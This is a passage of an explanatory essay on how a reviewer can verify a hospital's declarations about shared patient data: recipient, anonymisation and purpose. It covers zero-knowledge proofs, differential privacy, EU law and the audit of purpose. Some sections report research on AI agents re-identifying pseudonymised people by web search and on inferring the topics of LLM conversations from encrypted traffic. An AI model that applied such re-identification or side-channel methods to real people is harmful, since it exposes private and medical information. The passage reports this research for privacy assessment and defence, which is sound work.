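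An auditor at University X can check who has opened the table, where the university stores it and which files have left its network. Counting the records a recipient takes and sends back can help decide whom to audit, and doesn't require reading them. For example, Epic alleges that RavillaMed, another company in the lawsuit, took more than 17,000 patient records in August 2025 and sent back far fewer than a company treating patients normally would.

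The hospital can also mark each copy. For example, it could pick 20 rows and round the patient's age up or down in a different pattern for each recipient. That gives about a million possible patterns, so if the hospital later finds the table at a sponsor, it can tell from the pattern whose copy it was. The marks slightly distort the data and are useful only if someone finds the leaked table. Two recipients who compare their copies could also find and remove some of the marks.

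The most effective protection is to withhold the table from the university. The hospital can instead encrypt K for a secure enclave, after checking by remote attestation that the enclave runs the agreed program. The university's researchers send questions to the enclave and receive only results, such as average survival by age band. A sponsor who borrowed a researcher's password would get statistics but no rows. The program would still have to limit the questions, and the arrangement's security depends on the hardware. The arrangement is also inconvenient for researchers who want to explore the data freely or combine it with their own.

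### Proving that a recipient is approved without naming it

The recipient's name can be sensitive. A series of data sets sent to a drug company could reveal an unannounced trial, and a manufacturer's list of suppliers may be a trade secret. The hospital can prove that the recipient is on an approved list without revealing which entry it is.

Suppose the reviewer has approved 1,024 recipients. It hashes each one's public key, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until, after ten rounds, one value R remains. To show that a key pk is on the list, the hospital needs only the ten neighbouring hashes, s₁ to s₁₀, that lead from that key to R:

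$$h_0 = H(pk), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, s_i), \qquad h_{10} = R$$

(In some rounds the neighbour comes first, so the order inside the brackets is reversed.) Since these values would reveal the key, the hospital keeps them secret and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows them. The same proof must show that the hospital used pk to encrypt K:

$$E = \mathrm{Enc}(pk, K; \rho)$$

Here E is the encrypted K that leaves the hospital, and ρ is the random number used in the encryption. Without this second part of the proof, the hospital could use University X's key to complete the first part and then encrypt K for a stranger. The proof doesn't rule out that the hospital has also given the table to someone else.

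The delivery mustn't reveal the recipient's name either. The hospital could put the encrypted files in a shared mailbox. All approved recipients would download every file, but each could open only its own. The university would have to replace its signed receipt with a proof that some approved recipient had signed. Otsuka and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs hide what a credential contains but not when and how often someone uses it. If only three of the 1,024 recipients work on sepsis, a declaration that mentions sepsis also narrows the possible recipients to three.

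Hiding the names prevents the reviewer from seeing that one recipient is suddenly collecting thousands of records. The hospital could provide each recipient's monthly total under a pseudonym, but a recipient with an unusual total might be easy to recognise.

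## Can the declared degree of anonymisation be verified?

A reviewer can verify some claims of anonymisation exactly, but can test others only by trying to identify people in the data. A program can compute k, the measure used in k-anonymity, from the table. To verify epsilon, the measure used in differential privacy, the reviewer has to check the procedure that produced the table, including its random numbers. Free text has no agreed measure, so the reviewer has to test whether someone can identify the patients. Even if the declared number is correct, University X may still be able to recognise someone, because that also depends on what the university already knows and what the hospital has released before.

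### Four kinds of claim

Data is pseudonymised if codes replace the names and someone keeps the key that links the codes to people. In EU law, data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out how to apply this test in a July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The risk of identification needn't be zero, but it must be "insignificant in reality".

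"Anonymous" is therefore a judgement about risk, whereas k and epsilon (ε) are calculable numbers. The value of k is the size of the smallest group in the table, and epsilon limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result.

| Declaration | What it describes | What a reviewer can do without reading |
|---|---|---|
| "pseudonymised" | the data, and a key kept elsewhere | have a program confirm that no column contains names, and audit who holds the key |
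| "k = 10" | the table | have a program count, with a mathematical proof or in a secure enclave |
| "ε = 1" | the procedure that produced the result | check the code and the source of its random numbers |
| "anonymous" on a letter | a judgement about the text | commission attempts to identify the patient |

### What "k = 10" leaves open

Suppose the sepsis table has a column for the patient's underlying condition, and two of its groups look like this:

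| Age band | Sex | Postcode area | Patients | Underlying condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | male | 481 | 10 | HIV (10) |
| 30–39 | female | 481 | 12 | diabetes (5), kidney disease (4), none (3) |

If all other groups have at least ten patients, "k = 10" is true. A neighbour who knows that a 34-year-old man from area 481 had sepsis at this hospital can't tell which of the ten rows is his. But all ten rows list HIV, so the neighbour learns that he has it. The same would happen with a group of 50 if every row listed HIV.

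The EDPB's "No Inference" criterion covers this problem. In one of its examples, a chart shows only the number of diagnoses for each combination of sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these three facts about a person, and knows that the person is in the data, may still be able to infer the diagnosis. This can happen when all, or an overwhelming majority, of the people who share those three characteristics have the same diagnosis.

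A common remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires at least ℓ different conditions in every group. The reviewer can verify this in the same way as k, with a program that counts conditions instead of rows. But a group of nine patients with HIV and one with diabetes satisfies ℓ = 2, and the neighbour would still be 90% sure that the patient has HIV. The hospital could also limit the share of the most common condition, for example to half of each group.

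Columns other than the admission date can also make a declared k misleading. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender are together unique for 87% of the American population. The EDPB's "No Record Isolation" criterion is broader and covers any combination of values in the data that belongs to only one person. If the sepsis table includes blood results to one decimal place, nearly every row will be unique, whatever its k for age, sex and postcode. The table may still be anonymous, but the hospital has to examine whether anyone could use the blood results to single out a patient. The declaration should therefore name the columns that k covers, as in "k = 10 for age band, sex and postcode".

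Measuring anonymisation by the smallest group fits the law. According to the EDPB, a data set is anonymous only if the anonymisation works for everyone in it, so one group of three is still a problem even if the average group size is 40.

### Why reading doesn't reveal epsilon

A procedure M satisfies differential privacy if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set of results S and for any two data sets D and D' that differ only in one person's data. At ε = 1, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7. If a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain man is in the data, the published results can make the neighbour at most 73% sure.

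Procedures usually achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose the hospital publishes only the number of patients in each cell. Adding or removing one patient changes one cell's count by one, so the hospital can add noise with an average size of 1/ε to each count. It draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. At ε = 1, a count of 14 will typically become something like 13 or 15. At ε = 0.1, the published counts are off by ten on average.

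Reading the output barely helps in checking ε. A cell containing 15 could be 14 plus noise, or 15 with no noise. The reviewer instead has to establish that the code adds enough noise, that the hospital ran this code on the real records, and that nobody picked the random numbers.

Biswas and Cormode (2022) point out in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* that a dishonest publisher could also manipulate a statistic and blame the random noise, which nobody can inspect without undoing the protection. Suppose 46 patients died of sepsis and the hospital publishes 40. At ε = 1, noise would lower the number by six or more only about once in 800 releases, so the excuse is weak. At ε = 0.1, which gives stronger privacy, this would happen 27% of the time, so the excuse is more plausible.

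### Proving that the noise is honest

Biswas and Cormode's solution for counts is to combine private and public randomness and have the publisher prove, in zero knowledge, that it used both correctly. A simple version could work like this:

1. The hospital picks n secret random bits, $b_1$ to $b_n$, and commits to them.
2. The reviewer then publishes n random bits of its own, $r_1$ to $r_n$.
3. The hospital combines each pair into a noise bit, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal.
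4. It publishes the noisy count, with a proof that it used the committed bits and the true count.

$$\text{published count} = \text{true count} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (b_i \oplus r_i) - \frac{n}{2}$$

The hospital fixed its bits before seeing the reviewer's, so it can't control the noise, and it keeps them secret, so the reviewer can't subtract the noise. This kind of noise has a limited range, so it satisfies a slightly weaker form of differential privacy that allows a tiny probability of failure. The scheme also relies on the hospital to pick its bits at random. If it set them all to zero, the noise would still have the right distribution, but anyone who guessed this could work out the noise from the public bits.

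An earlier paper with the same title, by Narayan, Feldman and colleagues (2015), gives an idea of how much computation verification requires. Their system, VerDP, accepts only queries in a special language that allows software to certify them as differentially private, and then proves that the answer is correct. For a histogram of 63,488 entries, 32 rented servers needed just under two hours to generate the proof. The proof took up 20 kilobytes, and checking it took about a second. This would be practical for a hospital that publishes monthly statistics, but not for a public website that answers questions immediately.

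Later work has aimed for proofs that need less computation and cover more kinds of query. Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir (2022), in *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling*, use short proofs and report practical performance. Noise distributions such as Laplace use decimals, but the proofs require whole numbers. Rounding can weaken the guarantee, so they set a precise limit on the error. In their example, people answer a question about their age from a digitally signed identity card, so the proof also covers where the data came from. The hospital's records usually have no such signature. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) extends this line of work to medians.

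An enclave can run the same code with far less computation and draw the random numbers itself. But the hospital could restart the program until it got noise it liked. To prevent this, the program could derive its random numbers from a secret key inside the enclave, the commitment to the patient data and a number from the reviewer. Rerunning the program on the same data would then produce the same noise.

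### Testing epsilon by experiment

A reviewer who can't obtain a proof can test the program statistically. The tester runs it many times on two sets of invented records that differ by one patient, and counts how often some chosen result occurs. If the result occurs with probability $p_1$ with the patient and $p_0$ without, the definition implies

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Suppose the hospital declares ε = 1, but a programming error has made the noise a third of the size it should be. The tester can detect this without real patient data by putting three invented patients in a cell, then four, and running the program 1,000 times on each version. The published number should be four or more about 25 times with three patients and about 500 times with four. The ratio is 20, which corresponds to ε = 3. After allowing for chance, the tester can be 95% confident that ε is at least about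 2.5, so the declaration is false.

Such tests have exposed errors in published software. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues audited an open-source program for training AI models and concluded with 99.99999999% confidence that it did not provide the privacy claimed for it.

A passed test proves much less, because it only gives a lower limit for ε. The program might add enough noise to the tested cells but none to cells from one particular postcode. Large values of ε also take many runs to establish. Even if a result always occurs with the patient included and never without, 1,000 runs of each version can't establish an ε above about 5.6, and reaching 12 would take about 600,000 runs of each. That may be feasible for a table of counts, which takes a fraction of a second to compute, but not if every run trains a large AI model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023)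 describe a method that needs only one training run. It adds many test records at random and checks how many of them an attacker can recognise, but its limits are often looser.

The tester must also know that the hospital ran the tested program on the real records, which again requires a proof or an attested enclave.

### Twelve true declarations

True declarations can mislead when the same patients appear in several releases. Under the basic rule for combining differentially private results, the values of ε add up:

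$$e^{1} \times e^{1} \times \dots \times e^{1} = e^{12} \approx 163{,}000$$

If the hospital publishes statistics on the same patients every month at ε = 1, each declaration is correct and limits the change in probability to a factor of 2.7. After a year, the combined guarantee for the twelve releases is only ε = 12, or a factor of about 163,000. The neighbour who began at 50% could in theory become 99.9994% sure. The declarations no longer rule out this worst case, although the actual releases may reveal much less.

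The sum grows only for patients who appear more than once. If each release covers only that month's admissions, a patient admitted once keeps the guarantee of ε = 1, while one admitted three times has a guarantee of ε = 3.

A reviewer can track the total ε without seeing any results, because each declaration includes its own ε. The reviewer could set an annual limit of, say, 3 and reject further releases once the hospital reaches it. The total should include releases to every recipient, since University X and a sponsor might pool their data.

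No such sum exists for k, although comparing two tables can expose a patient there too. The EDPB gives an example about salaries. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report states that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000. Both figures are group totals, but anyone who has both can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

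To catch this in the hospital's tables, a program has to compare each new table with all the earlier ones. An enclave could run that program if the hospital kept encrypted copies of the earlier tables, but then the hospital couldn't delete its outputs after sending them. The hospital could then declare "k = 10, compared with all releases since January", and the same program could confirm it.

### Letters that a language model can trace

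In a letter or case report, almost any detail can identify someone. Language models have made it much cheaper to follow up such details.

Anthropic published transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect them. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web search profiles of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of these names correct after checking by hand. Tianshi Li had earlier identified six of 24 scientists from the same collection. Neither result is certain, because nobody had a list of the true identities.

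Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 338 people whose identities they knew, all users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model first removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts. The agent then correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

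They also built a method that compares large collections of profiles without searching the web. When 99% of its matches had to be correct, it matched 45.1% of the Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. At the same precision, it linked the accounts of only 2.8% of the people who discussed films in different Reddit forums.

These rates don't transfer directly to patients. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, and scientists describe work they have also published. Most patients leave fewer public traces of their illness. On the other hand, the agent refused or gave no name for 22 of the 33 scientists, and an attacker might use a model that doesn't refuse. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification even cheaper.

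The reviewer could test the letters with the same kind of agent. If it tried to identify the patients in 200 randomly chosen letters and found none, the reviewer could be 95% confident that it would succeed with fewer than 1.5% of all the letters. At the prices above, this test would cost between $200 and $800. But 1.5% of 10,000 letters is still 150 patients, and the result holds only for that agent and the information available to it. A neighbour or former colleague may recognise a patient who couldn't be identified through a web search.

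Web searches can also leak the content. An agent that searches for "mayor's wife admitted after fire" reveals that detail to the search engine, even if the agent runs in an enclave, so it would need a stored copy of public websites instead of live search. Testing with letters about invented patients doesn't solve the problem, because there is nothing about them online to find. Using volunteers' real letters, with their permission, would give a more realistic result.

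### Anonymous for whom?

The same table can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with pseudonyms and sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive the data.

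The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises three findings. An opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the EDPS didn't have to examine the comments' content, purpose or effect to establish this. Pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone, because the pseudonyms may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB had to inform people about Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because that duty depends on the SRB's position when it collected the data. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

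The case concerned the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the GDPR. In one of its examples, which is close to the sepsis table, a hospital sends an independent research institute extracts from patient records that don't identify anyone on their own. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute can find out. The hospital still has to treat them as personal data if it can identify the patients itself.

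This changes what the hospital should declare. "Anonymous" without a recipient is incomplete, while "anonymous for University X" can be true or false. The answer depends on several facts that the table doesn't contain:

- **The university's role.** If the university analyses the table on the hospital's instructions, the EDPB judges the table from the hospital's position, so it is personal data. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* finds this hard to follow, since the same file would be anonymous in the hands of an independent recipient with no better means of identifying anyone.
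- **Other data.** The university may hold, or be able to obtain, records that identify the patients. It can also hire someone with the necessary skills, so its own lack of expertise isn't enough.
- **Later recipients.** If the university is reasonably likely to pass the table to a sponsor, and the hospital can't rule out that the sponsor could identify patients, the EDPB treats the table as personal data for the university too.
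- **Contracts.** A clause that forbids re-identification helps, but the EDPB doesn't treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures.

These facts also matter in the example of the ten men with HIV. The neighbour needs the table to infer the man's condition. The table might count as anonymous if the university restricts access to a few researchers who don't know which patients are in it, but it would not if it were on a public website.

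The reviewer can check the university's role in the contract and ask which related data sets it holds, but can't be sure that the list is complete. An easier option is what the EDPB calls the simplified approach, in which the hospital ignores the differences between recipients and assumes that anyone might have the means to identify a patient. The reviewer then doesn't need to investigate the university, but the hospital has to remove more detail, some of which the researchers may need. With either approach, the hospital should document its tests, and the reviewer can usually read that documentation without seeing a patient record.

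An honest declaration can also become false over time, because new data leaks and better software may make patients identifiable. The EDPB therefore recommends periodic reassessment. The hospital could add to its declaration a date by which it will test the table again.

### Rules still under negotiation

The EDPB's guidelines are not final. It accepted comments on them until 30 October 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, still calls them a draft.

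The wording of the GDPR may also change. According to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), the European Commission's proposal to judge identifiability separately for each organisation also covers onward transfer. A later recipient's ability to identify people wouldn't by itself make the information personal for the current holder. University X might then be able to treat the table as anonymous even if it planned to give the table to a sponsor who could recognise the patients. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that this goes beyond the Court's judgment, though the article considers their reading of the judgment too broad.

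The member states would rather keep the current definition. They agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and Lewis Silkin explains that they would add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal. In The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, critics warn that many pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data is personal. That would make the operator's own declaration more important and harder to challenge. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts a position, and it had not done so when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) appeared on 24 November.

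### Where staff do read the results

In trusted research environments, by contrast, trained staff must read results, such as a table of averages or a graph, before researchers can take them out. These environments are secure computer systems in which approved researchers can analyse sensitive data but not download it. At OpenSAFELY, which runs researchers' programs on the records of family-doctor patients in England, two people check each result before its release.

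The checkers look for groups below a minimum size, often between five and ten people, and for totals that someone could subtract from each other. They also notice problems that a test for k would miss, such as a graph with one dot far from the others or a table that gives the oldest patient's age as 104. But they can't tell by reading whether noisy numbers really satisfy ε = 1, and they may not remember a similar table from last year.

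The sepsis table would probably never leave such an environment, whatever its k, because it has a row for each patient. Researchers would normally get only summaries. If the hospital adopted this rule, most of its data exports would become tables of counts, and proofs and differential privacy work much better on those than on individual rows.

The hospital couldn't have staff read every output, though. At ten minutes each, 10,000 outputs a month would take about 1,670 hours, which is full-time work for ten people, or twenty if two people check each output. Some research environments therefore use software such as SACRO, a British toolkit that runs standard checks on results and leaves the decision to a human checker. The hospital could let software clear simple tables of counts and have doctors read only the outputs that don't fit a standard format, such as graphs and case reports.

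## Can the declared purpose be verified?

A reviewer can sometimes show that a declared purpose is false, but can hardly ever confirm that it is true. Purpose is the hardest of the three items to verify because the payload doesn't determine it. It depends on what people at University X intend to do with the sepsis table, and they may not have decided yet. Logs and network traffic provide some evidence, but limiting what the recipient can do with the data usually works better, because software can enforce a limit whatever the recipient's purpose is.

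### One table, two uses

Suppose the table shows that patients over 70 in postcode area 481 spend twice as long in intensive care as other patients. A researcher could use this to find out whether doctors there refer patients too late, and an insurer could use it to charge older people there more. Both would need the same rows and might run the same statistical analysis, so a reviewer who read every cell still wouldn't know which of them the table was for.

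"Purpose" is also ambiguous here, because the sender and the recipient may have different ones. The hospital may send the table to support research while a professor at University X wants it for a consultancy job with an insurer. "Research" would then describe only the hospital's purpose. The declaration should make clear whose purpose it describes, and the hospital can only vouch for its own.

### Purpose as part of a plan

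An auditor needs to define what it means to act for a purpose before testing whether someone did. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) propose that an action is for a purpose if someone chooses it while planning to achieve that purpose, whether or not the plan succeeds. A doctor who orders a test to reach a diagnosis has ordered it for treatment even if the result is useless.

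The action has to be non-redundant, which means that the rest of the plan would work less well without it, but it doesn't have to be necessary. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, the doctor doesn't need to send the record to the first one in particular, but doing so is still for treatment.

Their main example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. After taking a patient's X-ray, he sends the medical record to his own practice. He says this was for treatment, but he also earns money from it. To investigate, the auditor builds a model of the doctor's choices:

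- In 90% of cases, the X-ray shows the problem and the doctor can make a diagnosis immediately.
- In the other 10%, he has to send the record to the practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time.
- A diagnosis is worth 12 points, and every extra step before it multiplies its value by a factor γ between 0 and 1, because delay is bad for the patient.

If the X-ray is clear and we assume γ is 0.9, an immediate diagnosis is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 points. Sending the record first lowers this to 0.9² × 12 = 9.72. A doctor who cared only about treatment would therefore never send the record after a clear X-ray.

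The auditor then compares the log with the model. Let L be the set of all courses of events that fit the log, and let $B_p$ be the set of those that the best plans for purpose p could produce. If the two sets have nothing in common,

$$L \cap B_p = \varnothing$$

the doctor did not act only for p. A log that records a clear X-ray followed by a referral meets this condition for treatment, so it exposes a violation. If the log records an unclear X-ray followed by a referral, the doctor did what good treatment required. But he would have done the same for the money, so the auditor can't rule out profit as his motive. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance, since some other purpose can nearly always explain the same actions. They add that this matters little, because the doctor is at least doing the right thing, possibly for the wrong reason. That is reassuring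 for a single referral, but less so for a data set that University X can keep and use again.

Prohibitions are easier to confirm. If the rule is "not for insurance pricing", the auditor compares the log with the best plans for pricing. If University X only compared the death rates under two antibiotics, without using age or postcode, no sensible plan for pricing would have produced that log, and the auditor can conclude that the university obeyed the rule. The auditor could still be wrong, because people may pursue a forbidden purpose clumsily, with actions that no optimal plan would include.

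### What the auditor has to know

The audit's accuracy depends on the model's. The doctor could object that he wanted a second opinion on a difficult X-ray, and he would be right if the model overestimated how often a clear image is enough. The audit would also flag an honest doctor's poor choice as a violation.

The reviewer's position is worse than the auditor's. In both logs above, the doctor takes an X-ray, sends the record and makes a diagnosis. The logs differ only in whether the X-ray was clear, and the reviewer may not look at X-rays. Because the reviewer sees only the actions, the set L contains both courses of events. One of them fits treatment, so the reviewer can't expose the violation either.

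Counting would help verify the declared purpose. If about 10% of X-rays are unclear, a doctor with 200 patients should refer about 20 of them. If he refers 60, chance probably doesn't explain the difference, although his patients may be unusually difficult cases. Similarly, a reviewer could ask why University X opened the sepsis table every week for a year after its study ended.

Mixed motives also make a declared purpose hard to verify. Tschantz and colleagues describe a man from Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He would drive if he had only one of them to attend, but he has to fly to make both. The organisers of the lecture could argue that he flew to Washington because of his job, and his employer could argue that this flight had nothing to do with the New York meeting. Adding up the values of the two purposes, which is the usual way to model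 them, doesn't settle who should pay for which flight. The same problem would arise with a professor who wants both a publication and a consultancy fee from the sepsis table.

### Inferring purpose from the destination

For apps, researchers have automated part of this inference. *Lalaine* (2022) presents a tool that compares the purposes in Apple's privacy labels with what apps do with the data. The researchers collected 366,685 iPhone apps and fully tested 5,102 of them. Software operated each app for three minutes on a modified iPhone, pressing buttons and filling in fields, while the tool decrypted what the app sent and recorded which functions requested personal data.

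A classifier then assigned one of Apple's purposes to each transmission, using 13 features such as the receiving company, the web address, and the part of the app's code that requested the data. For example, if code from an advertising company requests the phone's identifier and sends it to that company's server, the purpose is probably advertising.

| Result for the 5,102 apps | Apps |
|---|---|
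| At least one conflict between label and data | 3,423 |
| Label omitted data that the app sent | 3,281 |
| Label gave purposes that conflicted with the inferred ones | 1,628 |
| Label gave only some of the inferred purposes | 677 |

An app can appear in several rows. The 67% conflict rate doesn't apply to the whole App Store, because the researchers concentrated on apps that requested sensitive data or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies.

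When the researchers checked 1,000 of the inferred purposes by hand, 94.3% were correct. The complete tool did less well in a separate test. About 89% of the conflicts it reported were real, but it found only about 61% of those that people had found by using the apps themselves. It recognised 98% of transmissions for analytics but only 68% of those for personalising the product, which can look like any other exchange between an app and its maker.

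The classifier learned from 259 apps by Apple and other well-known companies, using those apps' own privacy labels as the correct answers. It therefore detects departures from what those companies declare. If they all described some kind of advertising as "analytics", the classifier would learn to do so too.

Many of the false labels had an innocent explanation. The researchers examined the instructions that 18 suppliers of app components gave developers for filling in the label, and found 14 sets incomplete, wrong or vague. The analytics company Flurry collected precise locations through 76 apps, but its instructions didn't mention location.

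The hospital's reviewer could use the same idea without decrypting anything, since much of the evidence is in the destination. The reviewer would have reason to question a table labelled "research" that goes to an insurer's pricing department. But "University X" on the label is much weaker evidence of purpose than the name of an advertising network, because a university does research, teaches, treats patients and works for companies, while an app's advertising component does little besides advertising.

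### What encrypted traffic reveals

A reviewer could also look for evidence in the hospital's encrypted traffic with an AI provider. Many AI services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model has generated it. Encryption hides the token but hardly changes its length:

$$\text{encrypted size} = \text{original size} + \text{constant}$$

Anyone who can observe the connection therefore sees a series of sizes and pauses, and this series differs somewhat from topic to topic.

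In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models from major providers. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, then trained classifiers to identify the money laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without raising false alarms.

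They also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5–20% of the target conversations without a single false alarm. In Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, the company cautions that these are projections from limited data. The limits are considerable. For four models, the projected share of correct alarms drops to 10.5% if the observer tries to find half of the target conversations, and one false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary questions would be enough to produce that figure:

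$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 10{,}000/2{,}343} \approx 10.5\%$$

"No false alarms" seems to mean none among a few thousand questions. That is too few to estimate the number of false alarms among the hospital's 10,000 monthly outputs.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. The results in this table are for GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because the defences worked unusually badly on it.

| Defence | Classifier's score without it | With it |
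|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections between August and October 2025, and Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk on its Azure service a practical one. However, *NetEcho*, a paper from October 2025, examined defences in seven common settings, found them ineffective, and reports recovering users' prompts and the models' answers with an average success rate of 95%.

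More recent work covers categories closer to a declared purpose. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted encrypted answers from ten open models into six kinds of request, such as summarising, programming and mathematics, with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They also observed teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including research, clinical reasoning and contract analysis, and identified the task in about 85% of cases. Using the traffic of a single agent, they identified it in 66.5% or 78% of cases, depending on how the team was organised.

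These conditions favoured the observer, who knew all the possible tasks beforehand and had labelled examples of each. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on teams organised in one way and tested on teams organised in another. Even at 67.4% accuracy, a reviewer who compared the hospital's declarations with the traffic would find about 3,260 apparent contradictions a month if every declaration were true.

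The method also reveals little about the sepsis table itself, because the pattern it relies on comes from the exchange between the agent and a model. Once the hospital sends the finished table as an encrypted file, an observer sees mainly its size, which would be the same whether it went to a researcher or an insurer.

### Contradicting a declaration by spying

If the traffic suggests that a conversation labelled "appointment scheduling" was about HIV treatment, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the label but has also learned something protected by medical secrecy. The rule against reading the content exists to protect the patient, who is no better off if the reviewer infers the topic from packet sizes instead. Microsoft presents the technique as a danger because a government could use it to find people who ask about protests or banned material.

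Relying on traffic would also give the reviewer a reason to prefer weak protection. The random text is on by default, but customers can switch it off, according to OpenAI's developer documentation (*Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*). A reviewer could require the hospital to switch it off, but that would also expose the patients to everyone else on the network path.

The reviewer could instead run the classifier in a secure enclave that reports only whether the traffic fits the declaration. But if the hospital accepts an enclave, software inside it can read the conversation directly, which is far more reliable than guessing the purpose from packet sizes.

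### Restricting use instead of verifying intent

Because of these difficulties, Tschantz and colleagues see a good case for rules that remove the temptation. For example, many hospitals would forbid a doctor to refer patients to his own practice, or would require a second opinion. The auditor then only has to check whether the doctor made such a referral, not why.

Purpose-based access control applies this idea to software. In a simple version, an administrator assigns permitted purposes to each data set and each job role, and the system grants access if the purposes match. A researcher could open the sepsis table because her role and the table are both labelled "research". But someone has to decide which role serves which purpose, and once the researcher has the table, the software doesn't stop her from using it for something else.

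According to *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), one of the most serious problems with such systems is that they usually treat a purpose as a label without meaning. The paper proposes checking both whether the user may perform this action on this data for the stated purpose and whether the purpose can still be achieved. For example, if the study protocol requires a statistician's approval before publication and no statistician has access, the system could detect that the stated purpose cannot be achieved.

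Other designs attach the purpose to a sequence of steps or to program code. If the programming language supports it, a compiler can reject a program in which data labelled "research" flows into a part labelled "marketing". Another approach flags requests that differ from earlier requests for the same purpose. It could catch a "researcher" who suddenly downloads every row, but it would also flag a new kind of study.

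The hospital could combine several restrictions in an approved project. University X submits a protocol, an ethics committee approves it, and the table stays in an enclave that runs only the analyses in the protocol. Each part of the promise then becomes something that a program or an auditor can check:

| Promise | Restriction |
|---|---|
| "for research on sepsis" | the enclave runs only the approved analyses |
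| "by the research team" | only named people can log in |
| "for this project" | access ends on a fixed date |
| "not for insurance pricing" | nobody can add customer data or obtain results about individuals |

The reviewer can confirm the first restriction by remote attestation and the others from the enclave's settings, without seeing patient data or asking about anyone's motives. The ethics committee still has to judge whether the protocol describes real research, but it can do that by reading the protocol.

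The restrictions don't control how people use the results. If the approved analysis produces the average stay in intensive care by age band and postcode, an insurer who reads the published paper can use those averages to set prices. The hospital could require broader postcode areas, but some useful findings will always help insurers too.

AI developers have the same difficulty with capabilities such as finding security holes in software, which they may offer in full only to vetted customers with a stated use. A developer can check a customer's identity and employer, and whether the owner of a system has agreed to the test. But it learns little about intent from these checks, because someone hired to test a bank's defences and someone planning to rob it need many of the same answers. Limiting the capability to systems whose owners have agreed would help more, since trying to scan any other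 system would contradict the stated use whatever the customer's motive. To enforce that limit, the developer would again have to observe some of what the customer does.

### What the law requires, and where it stops

The GDPR's purpose limitation principle allows an organisation to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids later processing that is incompatible with them. Later scientific research does not count as incompatible if suitable safeguards are in place. This gives organisations a reason to declare "research" as their purpose, so the reviewer should examine that claim with particular care.

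The GDPR's duties, including purpose limitation, don't cover anonymous data. If the sepsis table is anonymous for University X, as the hospital claims, the regulation doesn't prevent the university from using it for insurance pricing. The better the anonymisation, the more the declared purpose depends on a contract or technical restrictions to enforce it.

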